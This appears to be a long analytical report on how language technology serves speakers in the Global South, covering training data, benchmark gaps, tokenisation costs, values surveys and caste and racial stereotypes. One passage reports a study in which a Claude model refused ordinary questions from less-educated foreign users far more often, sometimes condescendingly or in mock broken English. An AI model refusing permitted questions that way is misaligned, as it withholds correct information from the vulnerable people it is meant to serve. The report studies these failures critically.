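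Missionaries have influenced how languages are defined as well as which texts are available. In many places they were the first to write a language down, which meant deciding which of several overlapping ways of speaking counted as one language. Khanna and Li, following other scholars, connect this "missionary linguistics" with current practice. Language codes represent each language as a fixed object with clear boundaries, and some commercial developers still use colonial-era translations and grammars. SIL, the Christian organisation that publishes Ethnologue, also maintains the main international standard for these codes. Critical research, including Khanna and Li's own count of 7,613 languages, also depends on this work.

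Developers have reasons to keep the Bible translations. Many speakers are Christians who value them, and without them some languages would have no text online at all. Developers also rely on the Bible partly because of where they look for text. Sefat, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) searched for other websites, removed most religious content, and still gathered more than 169,000 links in over 400 languages. Of those languages, 47 per cent were missing from major multilingual datasets.

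### Is "low-resource" a neutral description?

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little data for building language technology. Massoud and Ahmadi found 4,789 papers that apply this or a similar label to a total of 1,073 languages. These languages have anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers.

Critics object that the label "low-resource" presents a political outcome as a property of the language. Khanna and Li prefer "systematically under-resourced", because institutions chose to invest in some languages and not in others. The linguist Steven Bird also rejects terms that define languages by what they lack, and proposes "local languages" instead.

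Basque and Welsh are good evidence for the political view. Massoud and Ahmadi find that both score far higher in their index than expected for languages with such small populations, and attribute this to dedicated work by institutions and communities. Basque grammar doesn't make the language easier to digitise than Javanese. However, Basque and Welsh are both in rich countries, so they show the effect of money and organised effort more clearly than the effect of never having been colonised.

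Engineers choosing a training method need to know how much data a language has, whoever is to blame for a shortage, so it is fair to have a term that describes supply. But "low-resource" is too vague even for engineers. Mortazavi and colleagues point out that Persian, which researchers often call low-resource, has a text collection of 72.9 billion tokens. They call Persian "annotation-scarce" instead, because it lacks labelled material for certain tasks and specialist subjects, which gathering more web pages would not supply.

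Nigatu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their review. Lack of data was the most common reason for calling a language low-resource, but papers also cited poverty, exclusion from schools and government, a shortage of trained researchers, and how little say the speakers had. A widely used classification based on quantity of data puts Cherokee and Kalaallisut in the same class. About 2,000 of the 300,000 Cherokee people speak Cherokee, while Kalaallisut is the official language of Greenland and has some 50,000 speakers, yet Cherokee has better digital support. Collecting more text alone would not address the greatest threat to Cherokee, which is the loss of its speakers.

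An engineer can reasonably describe a shortage without explaining it, as long as they say what is lacking. Anyone deciding who should pay to end the shortage, or whether more data would help, also needs to know what caused it.

Simons, Thomas and White (2022) argue in *Assessing Digital Language Support on a Global Scale* that most people are multilingual and use different languages for different purposes, so full digital support for every language is neither realistic nor necessarily what speakers want. Their argument is a useful caution against treating every low score for digital support as an injustice, but it is less persuasive where people use English online because their own language isn't supported there.

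### Voices and pictures

Speech collections can be just as lopsided, sometimes because of a single project. *CANDOR* (2026) pools recordings of people with dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. Of the 2,057 speakers with the condition, 1,325 (64 per cent) speak English in the recordings. But 1,236 of those come from one project, and without it the English share falls to 11 per cent. Four African languages together account for 79 of the speakers with dysarthria in the collection. A person with dysarthria who speaks Luganda or Ga is disadvantaged by both language and disability, since few recordings exist that could train a system to understand them.

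In the 2010s, researchers noticed the same skew in photographs. Shankar and colleagues estimated in *No Classification without Representation* (2017) that about 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, then the standard collection for training image recognition, came from the United States, and about 3 per cent from China and India together. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries and colleagues tested commercial image-recognition programs on photographs of household goods from around the world. The programs did worse on pictures from poorer homes, and one labelled a bar of soap in Nepal as food.

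Those programs are long out of date, but the origins of datasets have changed less. Longpre and colleagues audited nearly 4,000 public datasets in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024). The number of languages and countries they covered had grown, but the balance between regions and between languages had not improved significantly since 2013.

### Credibility and concepts

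Khanna and Li call the exclusion of languages from training data a "digital-epistemic injustice". They borrow from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who distinguished two ways of wronging people as knowers in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little weight because of prejudice, as when a jury disbelieves a witness because he is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to understand or explain their own experience because society lacks the concepts for it. Those concepts are missing because people like them had little part in shaping society's ideas. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before anyone had named it.

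Khanna and Li argue that it is testimonial injustice when a model serves a Swahili speaker worse than an English speaker, because the system in effect treats the Swahili speaker's testimony as less credible. This stretches the idea too far, since a model that misunderstands a sentence has not judged whether the speaker is honest. The idea fits better where a person relies on the output. An immigration officer might read a garbled machine translation of an asylum claim, find contradictions in it, and blame the applicant. Even then, Fricker's definition requires prejudice, and an officer with no reason to suspect the translation may simply be mistaken.

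Their example of hermeneutical injustice is that most training collections have no isiZulu words for "dinosaur" or "evolution", which they say makes scientific discussion in isiZulu impossible. But isiZulu speakers can coin or borrow words whether or not the words appear in training data. Hermeneutical injustice also concerns how people understand their social experience, and dinosaurs are hardly part of that.

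The concept is more useful where a community has an idea that the people collecting its data don't account for. Nigatu and colleagues describe a project that recorded 24 hours of Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, to build a speech system. Community members then told the researchers that it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died, which left one speaker and about three and a half hours of speech. The researchers learned of this objection because they were working with the community, whereas a developer who downloads recordings from the web would probably never hear of it.

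## Do language models serve people in the Global South worse?

The strongest public models now answer exam questions almost as well in Swahili, Bengali and Hindi as in English, even though little of the text on the web is in those languages. Cheaper models still do much worse in some African languages, and most of the world's languages appear in none of the main tests.

### Exam questions in Yoruba and Hindi

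Laboratories most often quote scores on Global MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages. *Multilingual support*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives each model's score in a language as a percentage of its score in English. The table shows how far below 100 per cent each model falls in five of the languages, from the most capable model on the left to the smallest on the right.

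| Shortfall from English (%) | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Hindi | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Bengali | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Swahili | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Yoruba | 1.5 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 13.0 |

Percentages of this kind make a gap look smaller than it does to users, who notice wrong answers. If a small model gets 90 per cent of questions right in English and its Yoruba score is 13 per cent lower than that, it gets about 78 per cent right in Yoruba. Its errors rise from 10 in a hundred to about 22.

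All these scores also come from models with no limit on how long they could reason before answering. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the company's report on its tests of the model), Anthropic found that this setting raised the model's Global MMLU score by about seven percentage points compared with answering immediately. People who use a fast or free service may get accuracy closer to the lower score.

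The same system card, from early 2026, gives scores by language for models from three companies. These are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 92.9 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| Nepali | 89.1 | 91.8 | 90.3 |
| Swahili | 87.0 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Amharic | 86.7 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| Hausa | 84.1 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
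| Yoruba | 80.3 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
| Chichewa | 78.8 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Igbo | 76.7 | 88.1 | 85.3 |

The three models were within two points of one another in English but more than 11 points apart in Igbo. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst in Igbo, while the other two did worst in Yoruba. These differences probably come from how each company trained its model, since all three should have done worst in the same languages if the languages themselves were the cause.

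The gap has been shrinking fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in Yoruba was 79 per cent of its score in English, compared with 86 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 94 per cent for Sonnet 5.5. Part of the first increase may be due to the test setup, because the testers allowed Sonnet 4.5 much less reasoning.

More recent system cards are less informative because they report only averages. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0 per cent across the 42 languages. Anthropic classes only 12 of the 42 as low-resource, so an average can stay high even if a model does badly in a few languages. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88.7 per cent but scored 76.7 per cent in Igbo.

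Language models do better in India's major languages. MILU tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages that together have more than a billion speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.8 per cent in Hindi and 91.7 in English, and its lowest scores were 87.0 in Malayalam and 87.2 in Punjabi. Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher in Hindi than in English. For these ten languages, the gap with English on exam questions has nearly closed. The test leaves out India's smaller languages, including those of the Adivasis.

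### What the exams miss

Multiple-choice exams show that a model can read a language, but a chatbot also has to write it. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared how well somewhat older models performed on several tasks. Gemini 2.0 could identify the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or Amharic about as well as in English. The models did markedly worse at translating from English or French into African languages than at the other tasks. A model could therefore score very well on an exam in Zulu and still give advice in awkward or faulty Zulu.

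Translated exams are also a poor measure of local knowledge. INCLUDE is a better one, because it takes its questions from regional school and professional exams in 44 languages. Anthropic reported a score of 90.5 per cent for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, but this is again an average across languages. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a test of questions about local culture, found that scores varied widely among African languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 82 per cent right in Hausa, 52 per cent in Igbo and 51 per cent in Oromo. No small open model in the comparison got more than 26 per cent in any language.

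In *AfrIFact*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested fact-checking, a task closer to everyday use. Native speakers of ten African languages read local news stories and Wikipedia articles on local subjects, then wrote claims about them. A model received a document and a claim, and had to decide whether the document supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. Azime and colleagues concluded that language models cannot yet do this dependably in African languages. Because the document contained the answer, ignorance of African affairs cannot explain much of this weakness. Developers can correct some of it by adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which improved the performance of one model, AfriqueQwen-14B, by up to 43 per cent, or by training models further on the task, which raised accuracy by up to 26 per cent.

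The worst-served languages are probably those for which AI companies do not publish scores. Wolof, Twi and Lingala are not in the multilingual test Global MMLU. On a similar test in African languages, GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 76.8 per cent in Swahili but only 41.8 in Twi and 34.8 in Wolof. Random guessing would have scored 25. Newer models have probably improved, but companies' published scores do not show by how much.

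### Knowing when not to answer

An organisation can cope with a fallible model by letting it answer only when it is confident and passing the other questions to a person. This works only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested whether this holds for seven small to medium-sized open models, using 500 exam questions in English and each of 16 African languages. Grimbly measured confidence as the probability that a model gave to the answer it chose.

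When one of a model's right answers was paired at random with one of its wrong answers, the right answer had the higher confidence 82 per cent of the time in English and 60 per cent of the time in the African languages. Chance alone would give 50 per cent.

Grimbly then calculated that a model could answer only 7.6 per cent of questions in the African languages if it had to keep its error rate as low as in English. A health service that insisted on the English standard would have to pass more than nine in ten questions to its staff, which would defeat the purpose of having the model. Rescaling the confidence scores can make them match the model's actual accuracy, but it doesn't help here because the model would still rank the questions in the same order.

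The models may be poor at judging their own answers in Zulu or Hausa, or they may find the questions harder in those languages. Grimbly's experiment cannot separate these explanations, because confidence may be a poor guide on difficult questions in any language. When the English test contained only questions hard enough to bring English accuracy down to the African level, the gap in confidence almost vanished. When Grimbly instead compared questions that were equally difficult in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were also less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty. The consequence for the health service is the same under either explanation, unless a larger model does better.

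### The price of a sentence

A model that is equally accurate in two languages can still cost more to use in one of them because of tokenisation, the step that cuts text into the tokens a model processes. The tokeniser learns its vocabulary from a sample of text. In the most common method, it starts with very small units and repeatedly joins pairs that often occur together, until the vocabulary is full. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words in a script that was rare in the sample stay split into fragments, which can be smaller than a single letter.

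Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. A model also writes its reply one token at a time, and its context window limits how many tokens it can handle at once.

In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) counted the tokens in texts translated into 20 African languages. GPT-5's tokeniser used an average of 1.22 tokens for an English word and 8.97 for an Amharic word, or 7.4 times as many.

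This overstates the penalty, because a translation can have fewer words than the original. The sentence "Take the child to the clinic today if the fever has not gone down by noon" has 16 words, but Amharic can express it in about ten, since "the child" is a single word and so is "if it has not gone down". The table applies Somide's averages to this sentence, using Somide's listed price for text sent to GPT-5 ($2.50 per million tokens) and a context window of 128,000 tokens.

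| | English | Amharic, ten words | Amharic, if it needed 16 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 20 | 90 | 144 |
| Price of sending it a million times | $49 | $224 | $359 |
| Time to write it, compared with English | 1 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Copies that fit in the context window | 6,600 | 1,400 | 900 |

These estimates come from averages, so the real count for this sentence would differ somewhat. Even at the lower estimate, an Amharic speaker waits more than four times as long for the same reply, and the model has to drop the start of a conversation much sooner. The price of one message is tiny, so someone using a free assistant would never notice it, but a clinic or bank paying for millions of messages would.

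Amharic is an extreme case. By Somide's measure, the GPT-5 multiples are 1.35 for Hausa, 1.54 for Swahili, 1.85 for Yoruba and 2.26 for Zulu. The Zulu figure is probably too high for the same reason as the Amharic one, since each Zulu word also conveys a lot. Nigerian Pidgin, which takes much of its vocabulary from English, has a multiple of only about 1.03.

The pattern follows writing systems more closely than colonial status. Hausa does as well as Afrikaans, which grew out of Dutch settlement in South Africa. Bambara, a language of Mali, has a multiple of 1.98 in the Latin alphabet and 8.92 in N'Ko, a script invented in West Africa. A critic of colonialism could fairly reply that African languages are written in the Latin alphabet largely because of missionaries and colonial governments, and that people who chose an African script are now disadvantaged for it again.

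Developers can reduce the penalty. Meta cut the Amharic multiple from 9.68 in Llama 3.1 to 3.05 in Llama 4, with a larger vocabulary and far more multilingual text. In Google's Gemma 4, it is 2.47. Of the 11 tokenisers that Somide compared in full, only Qwen 3's does much better than the rest on N'Ko, with a multiple of 5.96.

The choice of model can affect cost more than the language does. Somide estimates that a service handling a million long queries a month would cost $183,000 a year in English on GPT-5 and $1.35 million in Amharic. In Amharic on Gemma 4, it would cost $49,500, partly because Gemma 4 is much cheaper per token. These figures don't measure whether the answers would be as good.

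Somide expected the languages with the highest multiples to have the lowest accuracy, but found practically no correlation across 15 languages tested on GPT-4o (r = 0.04). Amharic had a high multiple and middling accuracy, while Wolof had a low multiple and the worst accuracy. With so few languages, the test could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, it shows that fixing the tokeniser will not by itself make a model good at Wolof.

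### Who seems to be asking

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara kept the questions in English and varied the description of the person asking, whereas the tests described above vary the language of the question. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Before each question they placed a short biography of an invented user, which indicated the person's level of schooling, whether English was their first language, or which country they came from. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, and compared the results with those from a run without biographies.

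On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. On the science questions, the drop was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama, and too small to be statistically significant for GPT-4. Accuracy dropped most for users with both disadvantages.

Nationality affected performance less than schooling did. For highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, only Claude's performance differed significantly by country. It did worse for Iranian users, but it did better for Chinese users than when it was given no biography. The differences between countries were larger for users with little schooling. Claude was also less accurate for women than for men.

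Claude refused to answer almost 11 per cent of the questions from less-educated foreign users, compared with 3.61 per cent when it was given no user biography. It answered many of the same questions correctly for other people, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the refusals. In one reply it wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences". The researchers judged 44 per cent of the refusals to less-educated users condescending or mocking, including some in imitation broken English. Claude also refused to answer some less-educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects such as nuclear power and women's health.

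GPT-4 and Llama refused these users no more often than anyone else, so the fault was specific to one model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on human ratings may have taught the model to decline to answer when it might mislead someone. If so, a rule meant to protect vulnerable users kept correct information from them.

The experiment does not reliably show how often this happens to real people. Few users introduce themselves with a biography, and the researchers acknowledge that the ones they used were caricatures, most of them written by a language model. They tested only questions in English. All three models are now out of date, and their refusal rates in particular may not predict those of newer models. The set-up has become more realistic in one respect, though, because chatbots can now remember details about a user from earlier conversations. A company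 could cheaply repeat the test on its current model.

A person's accent can also reveal where they come from, even when a system has no biography of them. Tests on AfriSpeech-200, a collection of more than 67,000 recordings from 13 African countries, showed that speech recognition did worse on African-accented English unless developers adapted it to local accents. A Nigerian who speaks English all day at work may therefore have to imitate another accent to use a voice assistant.

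### The work left to users

That kind of adjustment is an example of "alignment debt", the term Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) use in *Alignment Debt* for the extra work that falls on users when an AI system does not fit their language, culture, connection or needs. The idea draws on postcolonial computing, where researchers also ask whom designers treat as the normal user. Oyemike and colleagues asked 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, what challenges or concerns they had with AI tools. They sorted the answers into four types and could score 385 of the respondents.

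| Type of debt | What respondents ticked | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural and linguistic | It misunderstands my accent or language, lacks cultural awareness, is biased, or feels judgmental or rude | 51.9 |
| Infrastructural | It needs a stronger internet signal or takes too long to load | 43.1 |
| Epistemic | It gives wrong answers, shares misinformation, or doesn't show its sources or reasoning | 33.8 |
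| Interaction | I struggle with prompting or with being understood | 14.0 |

The paper reports that every scored respondent had at least one debt, but this is because the scoring left out people who had ticked nothing in any of the four types. Leaving them out barely changes the share with each type of debt. For example, the 200 people with a cultural or linguistic complaint are 52 per cent of those scored and 49 per cent of the whole sample.

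A bigger problem is that the survey has no comparison group. Americans also get wrong answers and wait for pages to load, so the figures cannot show that Kenyans and Nigerians have it worse. The complaint most relevant to the argument, made by 29 per cent, was about accent or language. But respondents ticked a single box for both, so it is unclear whether they had trouble with Kenyan English or with Swahili.

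Besides complaints, the researchers measured one kind of extra work, which was checking answers against another source, usually Google. Of the people with an epistemic complaint, 91.5 per cent said they checked, compared with 80.8 per cent of the others. People with more types of complaint also tended to consult more sources, but the correlation was very weak (0.147, where 1 is perfect). The survey cannot show which came first. People may have started checking after they caught a model in an error, or people who habitually check may catch more errors.

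For the other three types, checking rates did not differ significantly. People with connection problems checked slightly less often than others (80.7 against 87.2 per cent). That difference could be chance, but Oyemike and colleagues plausibly suggest that it arises because looking something up needs the same poor connection. Kenyans complained about connections more often than Nigerians (47 against 34 per cent), which is a reason not to treat "African users" as one group.

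These findings are self-reported, and respondents may have exaggerated how careful they are. They were also an unusually advantaged group. Oyemike and colleagues recruited them through social media and professional networks. Of the respondents, 95 per cent were under 35 and 85 per cent had studied beyond secondary school. The questionnaire was available in English and French but not in Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba. Anyone who had never used an AI chatbot was ineligible, and people who had tried one and given up were unlikely to answer. The survey therefore largely misses people who don't use chatbots because the tools suit them so poorly.

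Even so, 79 per cent of the respondents used AI every day and 27 per cent had a paid version. Oyemike and colleagues conclude that people adopt these systems because they find them useful despite the poor fit. More broadly, the polling company Ipsos found in 2026 that people in Asia and Latin America were keener on AI than people in Europe and North America.

People may use a language model heavily and be enthusiastic about it even if it works less well for them than for others. Someone who cannot afford a doctor or a tutor may value a flawed answer more than someone who has both would, so a model could serve that person worse than it serves an American and still make more difference to their life.

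## Whose values, stereotypes and ways of writing do the models carry?

A model that passes exams in Hindi can still base its advice on American assumptions, link Dalits with dirty jobs, or make an Indian's emails read like an American's. It could have any one of these faults without the others. Critics often call all three Western bias, though caste prejudice is not Western. The quality of the evidence for these faults varies a good deal.

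### Asking a model survey questions

Researchers usually study a model's values by giving it questions from a survey that people have already answered, then measuring how far its answers are from those of each country's respondents. They most often use the World Values Survey. For its latest wave, interviewers questioned 93,728 people in 64 countries about subjects such as religion, work and politics, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

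Most such studies find that models lean Western. Nguyen's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared a dozen models from four parts of the world with 88 countries and found that the models clustered toward the positions of Western, English-speaking countries. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of ten models with 20 countries, in which the models were generally somewhere in the middle but matched the United States best.

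These positions are approximate. Nguyen used the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries by how traditional or secular their people are and by how much they value self-expression over economic and physical security. Changing only the tone of a prompt could move a model by 2.4 units on this map, which is comparable to the distance between countries. A researcher might therefore be able to place a model in the English-speaking region, but not to say that it is closer to Canada than to Britain.

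The format of the questions matters too. A survey makes the model pick one option, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for advice may get several paragraphs. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that changes that should make no difference, such as reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words, affected the answers. Researchers disagree about how forcing a choice affects the results. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which models' choices looked nearly random after corrections for the order and labels of the options, and another in which cultural effects became stronger when models could answer freely. A review of the field, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), reports a persistent tilt toward Western liberal norms, but adds that the values models express in questionnaires often differ from those they express in open conversation.

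People's answers also depend on how a question is worded. *LKValues* (2026), a survey of Sri Lankan values, found that many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important but supported it more strongly when the question described a situation. The researchers suspect that the term was unfamiliar. If they are right, comparing a model's answers with responses to the direct question would partly measure whether the model shares a misunderstanding of the term.

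### What models know about other countries

A model might give Western answers because it knows little about other people's values, or because it uses what it knows only when asked. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions and compared their answers with those of respondents in 13 countries. They first asked in English without mentioning a country, then tried four other prompts: asking in a language of the respondents' country, saying that the user came from there, asking the model to answer as a person from there, and asking it to predict what such a person would say.

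They scored each answer by its distance from the respondents' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's respondents call religion very important, 20 per cent rather important, 15 per cent not very important and 5 per cent not at all important. The four options are a third of the scale apart. If the model answers "rather important", its distance is

(0.60 × 1/3) + (0.20 × 0) + (0.15 × 1/3) + (0.05 × 2/3) = 0.28

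Even the best possible answer, "very important", would score 0.22, because people within the country disagree and a single answer cannot match them all. Part of every gap therefore comes from such disagreement.

With the plain English question, the models' average distances from the country's respondents were between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each of the other prompts reduced this distance. A negative number means that the distance increased.

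| Model | Question in the country's language | User comes from there | Answer as a person from there | Predict that person's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translation helped only Gemini, and only slightly, so a chatbot that responds in Hindi will not necessarily answer as Hindi speakers would. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict people's answers reduced its distance from them by about a fifth. Missing information therefore cannot explain the whole gap, and more training data from Jordan or India might not change a model's ordinary answers much. Developers would also have to decide when a model should use the information it has.

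This kind of knowledge may be rather shallow. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. A model could improve its score on religion in Jordan by using a crude but roughly accurate stereotype.

### Matching the majority

Scoring a model against a national average treats culture as a set of traits that belongs to a country, a view that postcolonial computing rejects. It can also reward a model for giving the answers of the country's dominant group. Judging by their totals, Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer from each model for each question, prompt and country. When a question has unordered options, the distance of a single answer is the share of respondents who chose something else. If 70 per cent of a country chose one option and 30 per cent another, a model that gives the majority's answer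 scores 0.3 and one that gives the minority's scores 0.7. A model that always agrees with the largest group therefore gets the lowest, and so the best, score on every such question.

The comparison groups were also narrower than the country names suggest, because each included only people interviewed in a particular language. "India" means Indians who answered in Hindi, which leaves out those who answered in Tamil or Bengali, and "Kenya" means Kenyans who answered in English.

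*Clash of Languages* (2026) examined how models' political lean changes with the language of the prompt, and whether the pattern follows the "civilisations" that the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed, such as Western, Islamic and Hindu. The match was no closer than chance could explain. Languages also had no fixed lean, since a gap between two languages on one topic could shrink or reverse on another.

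Some researchers now study differences within countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents from different social backgrounds as well as different countries, using a survey of 29 European countries and Israel. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) tests how far people share a common set of answers within ten countries, some ethnically uniform and others diverse. This is an improvement, but researchers still have to choose the groups, and a survey with few Adivasi respondents will provide little evidence about Adivasi women.

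Better measurement also doesn't settle whether a model should match anyone's opinions. In a country where most people think men have more right to scarce jobs than women, a chatbot that agreed would score well for matching local opinion but give women bad advice. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a closer match is better. Surveys seem useful for finding out which assumptions a model makes when it has no information about the user, but training a model to match them would give it the majority's opinions.

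### An AI built on ubuntu

In an essay for the magazine Aeon, which De Mauro (2026) quotes at length in *Colonialismo*, Fainos Mangena, a philosopher at the University of Zimbabwe, imagines someone in Harare asking a chatbot for advice about life. The answer depends partly on values that Western developers built in, which may conflict with the person's own. Mangena fears that over time the person will start to act on the model's values. He thinks developers should base an AI for Africa on the communal ethic of *ubuntu*, called *hunhu* in Shona. His earlier paper *African Ethics through Ubuntu* presents this ethic as an alternative to a Western outlook that defines reality "universally, objectively and in individual terms".

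The survey studies give some support to his claim about built-in values, and there is also some support for his fear about influence. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model shifted toward the opinions it expressed. The experiment does not show that years of ordinary advice would change how a person in Harare lives.

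It is harder to say what a developer should do differently. Suppose the person in Harare asks whether to take a job abroad and leave ageing parents behind. A model built on *hunhu* might start with what family members owe one another, while a more individualistic model would start with what the user wants. But relatives may disagree about who owes what, and many families expect daughters to provide the care. Advice that gives priority to the family's wishes could end up favouring the family's most powerful member.

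African scholars have raised similar doubts. *Beyond a buzzword* (University of Cape Town, 2025) welcomes the turn to ubuntu in AI ethics but objects that writers often assert its promise without showing how it would change the analysis. *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), from the same university, observes that in this way of thinking "Africa appears as a moral resource". Philosophers also describe ubuntu in different ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa*, some early scholars regarded it as a human quality or an attribute of the soul, and one saw it as a philosophy for resolving conflict.

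Vagueness is not a decisive objection to *hunhu*, because "helpfulness" is vague too, and developers have written long guidelines to define it. Nobody seems to have written such guidelines for *hunhu* and then asked Zimbabweans, including young women, whether they prefer the resulting advice.

### Caste and religion

Stereotypes are easier to test than values because a tester can change one word and compare the results. In *Casteist but Not Racist?* (2023), Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues wrote stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions of sentences about caste and religion in India, for instance with a Dalit or a Brahmin in the same role. A model with no preference would choose the stereotype half the time. GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and GPT-3.5 chose it in 63 to 79 per cent of the caste sentences and 69 to 72 per cent of the religious ones. When *MIT Technology Review* gave GPT-5 sentences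 from the same set in 2025, it chose the stereotype about three-quarters of the time.

Results from forced-choice tests are hard to interpret. If a model completes "The sewage cleaner is…" with "Dalit", the answer may reflect a prejudice or the real injustice that caste pushes Dalits into that work, and the test can't show which. Survey questions have a similar problem, since a model's answer may be its default or its prediction about other people.

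For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhury and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about weddings and other events in Indian lives, then compared the characters' religions and castes with the census. Dominant groups appeared far more often than their share of the population would suggest. Prompts that asked for more diversity helped only slightly and inconsistently. The researchers concluded that the imbalance was probably greater than in the training data. If so, collecting more text by Dalits and Muslims would help less than one might hope, because a model tends to repeat the most common case. All the models in these tests are now out of date.

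Prejudice can also enter through sentiment analysis programs, which few users ever see. These programs rate text as positive or negative, and platforms may use them to help moderate posts. Das, Guha and colleagues (2024) audited the Bengali programs in two public software libraries by comparing their ratings of sentences that were similar in meaning and structure but differed in the gender, religion or nationality of the people in them. Many ratings changed with the identity and with how the sentence expressed it. The programs also disagreed with one another, so a moderator's choice of software could affect whether a post about Hindus or Muslims looks hostile.

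Nova Ahmed, a computer scientist in Bangladesh, and her team ran translated interviews with young women in computing through existing models. She told BehanBox, in *The Biases And Blinkers Of Big Tech’s Language Models*, that the models sometimes rated a whole passage as positive if it opened positively, even though the women were describing serious difficulties.

Aindriya Barua, who built a tool called ShhorAI to detect hate speech in Indian languages, told the same publication that detection depends heavily on whom the abuse collected by developers targets and who labels it. Insults aimed at an upper-caste actress use different language from insults aimed at a Dalit activist, so a program trained on the former may miss the latter. Barua's project collected about 50,000 comments that platforms had left online, and roughly half were hate speech. Moderation had therefore missed a lot of hate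 speech, though the proportion can't be generalized to all comments because the project was looking for hate speech.

Image generators had similar faults earlier. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) asked people in Pakistan, India and Bangladesh to judge generated pictures of their own cultures. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, the programs failed to produce some cultural objects, amplified dominant cultures and repeated clichés. The findings about the pictures are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful because local people can spot errors that an outside tester would not think to look for.

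### Schalk makes plans

In *Insidious by Design*, the South African academics McKenna and Tshuma (2026) looked for subtler stereotypes by giving identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. For each of 12 names that suggest different races and genders, they asked for one story that began with the person getting out of bed and another about the person collecting a school-leaving certificate. They also asked four questions about economic development, for a total of 28 prompts per chatbot and 112 answers.

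None of the answers contained slurs, and most of the characters were sympathetic. But characters with Black African names tended to live in townships, worry about money and hope to rise above their circumstances. A character called Schalk, an Afrikaner name, had a bursary to study engineering and a timetable for the coming year. Female characters had rich feelings and close families, whereas male characters had projects to work on. In stories about Black men, the father was often dead or missing.

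The 16 answers about development described words like "underdeveloped" as problematic but still used standard development economics. None presented the theory, associated with the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney, that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. Only one mentioned Dambisa Moyo, a Zambian economist who argues that aid does harm, and it just noted that a debate exists.

McKenna and Tshuma call their findings "analytically suggestive rather than definitive", which is fair. They give examples but no counts, and they knew which name belonged to each story when they interpreted it. All three of the clearly Afrikaner names belong to men, so the comparison partly mixes race with gender. Some of the contrasts they quote also seem to compare different prompts. The Black character who straightens his sheets is getting out of bed, while Schalk, who plans to thank his teachers and enrol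 at university, has evidently just received his certificate, which would give any character more reason to make plans.

The findings about development are firmer because another researcher can easily check whether an answer mentions Rodney's theory. But a short answer to "What do developing countries need?" may name no theorists, so a fair test would also count mentions of Western ones.

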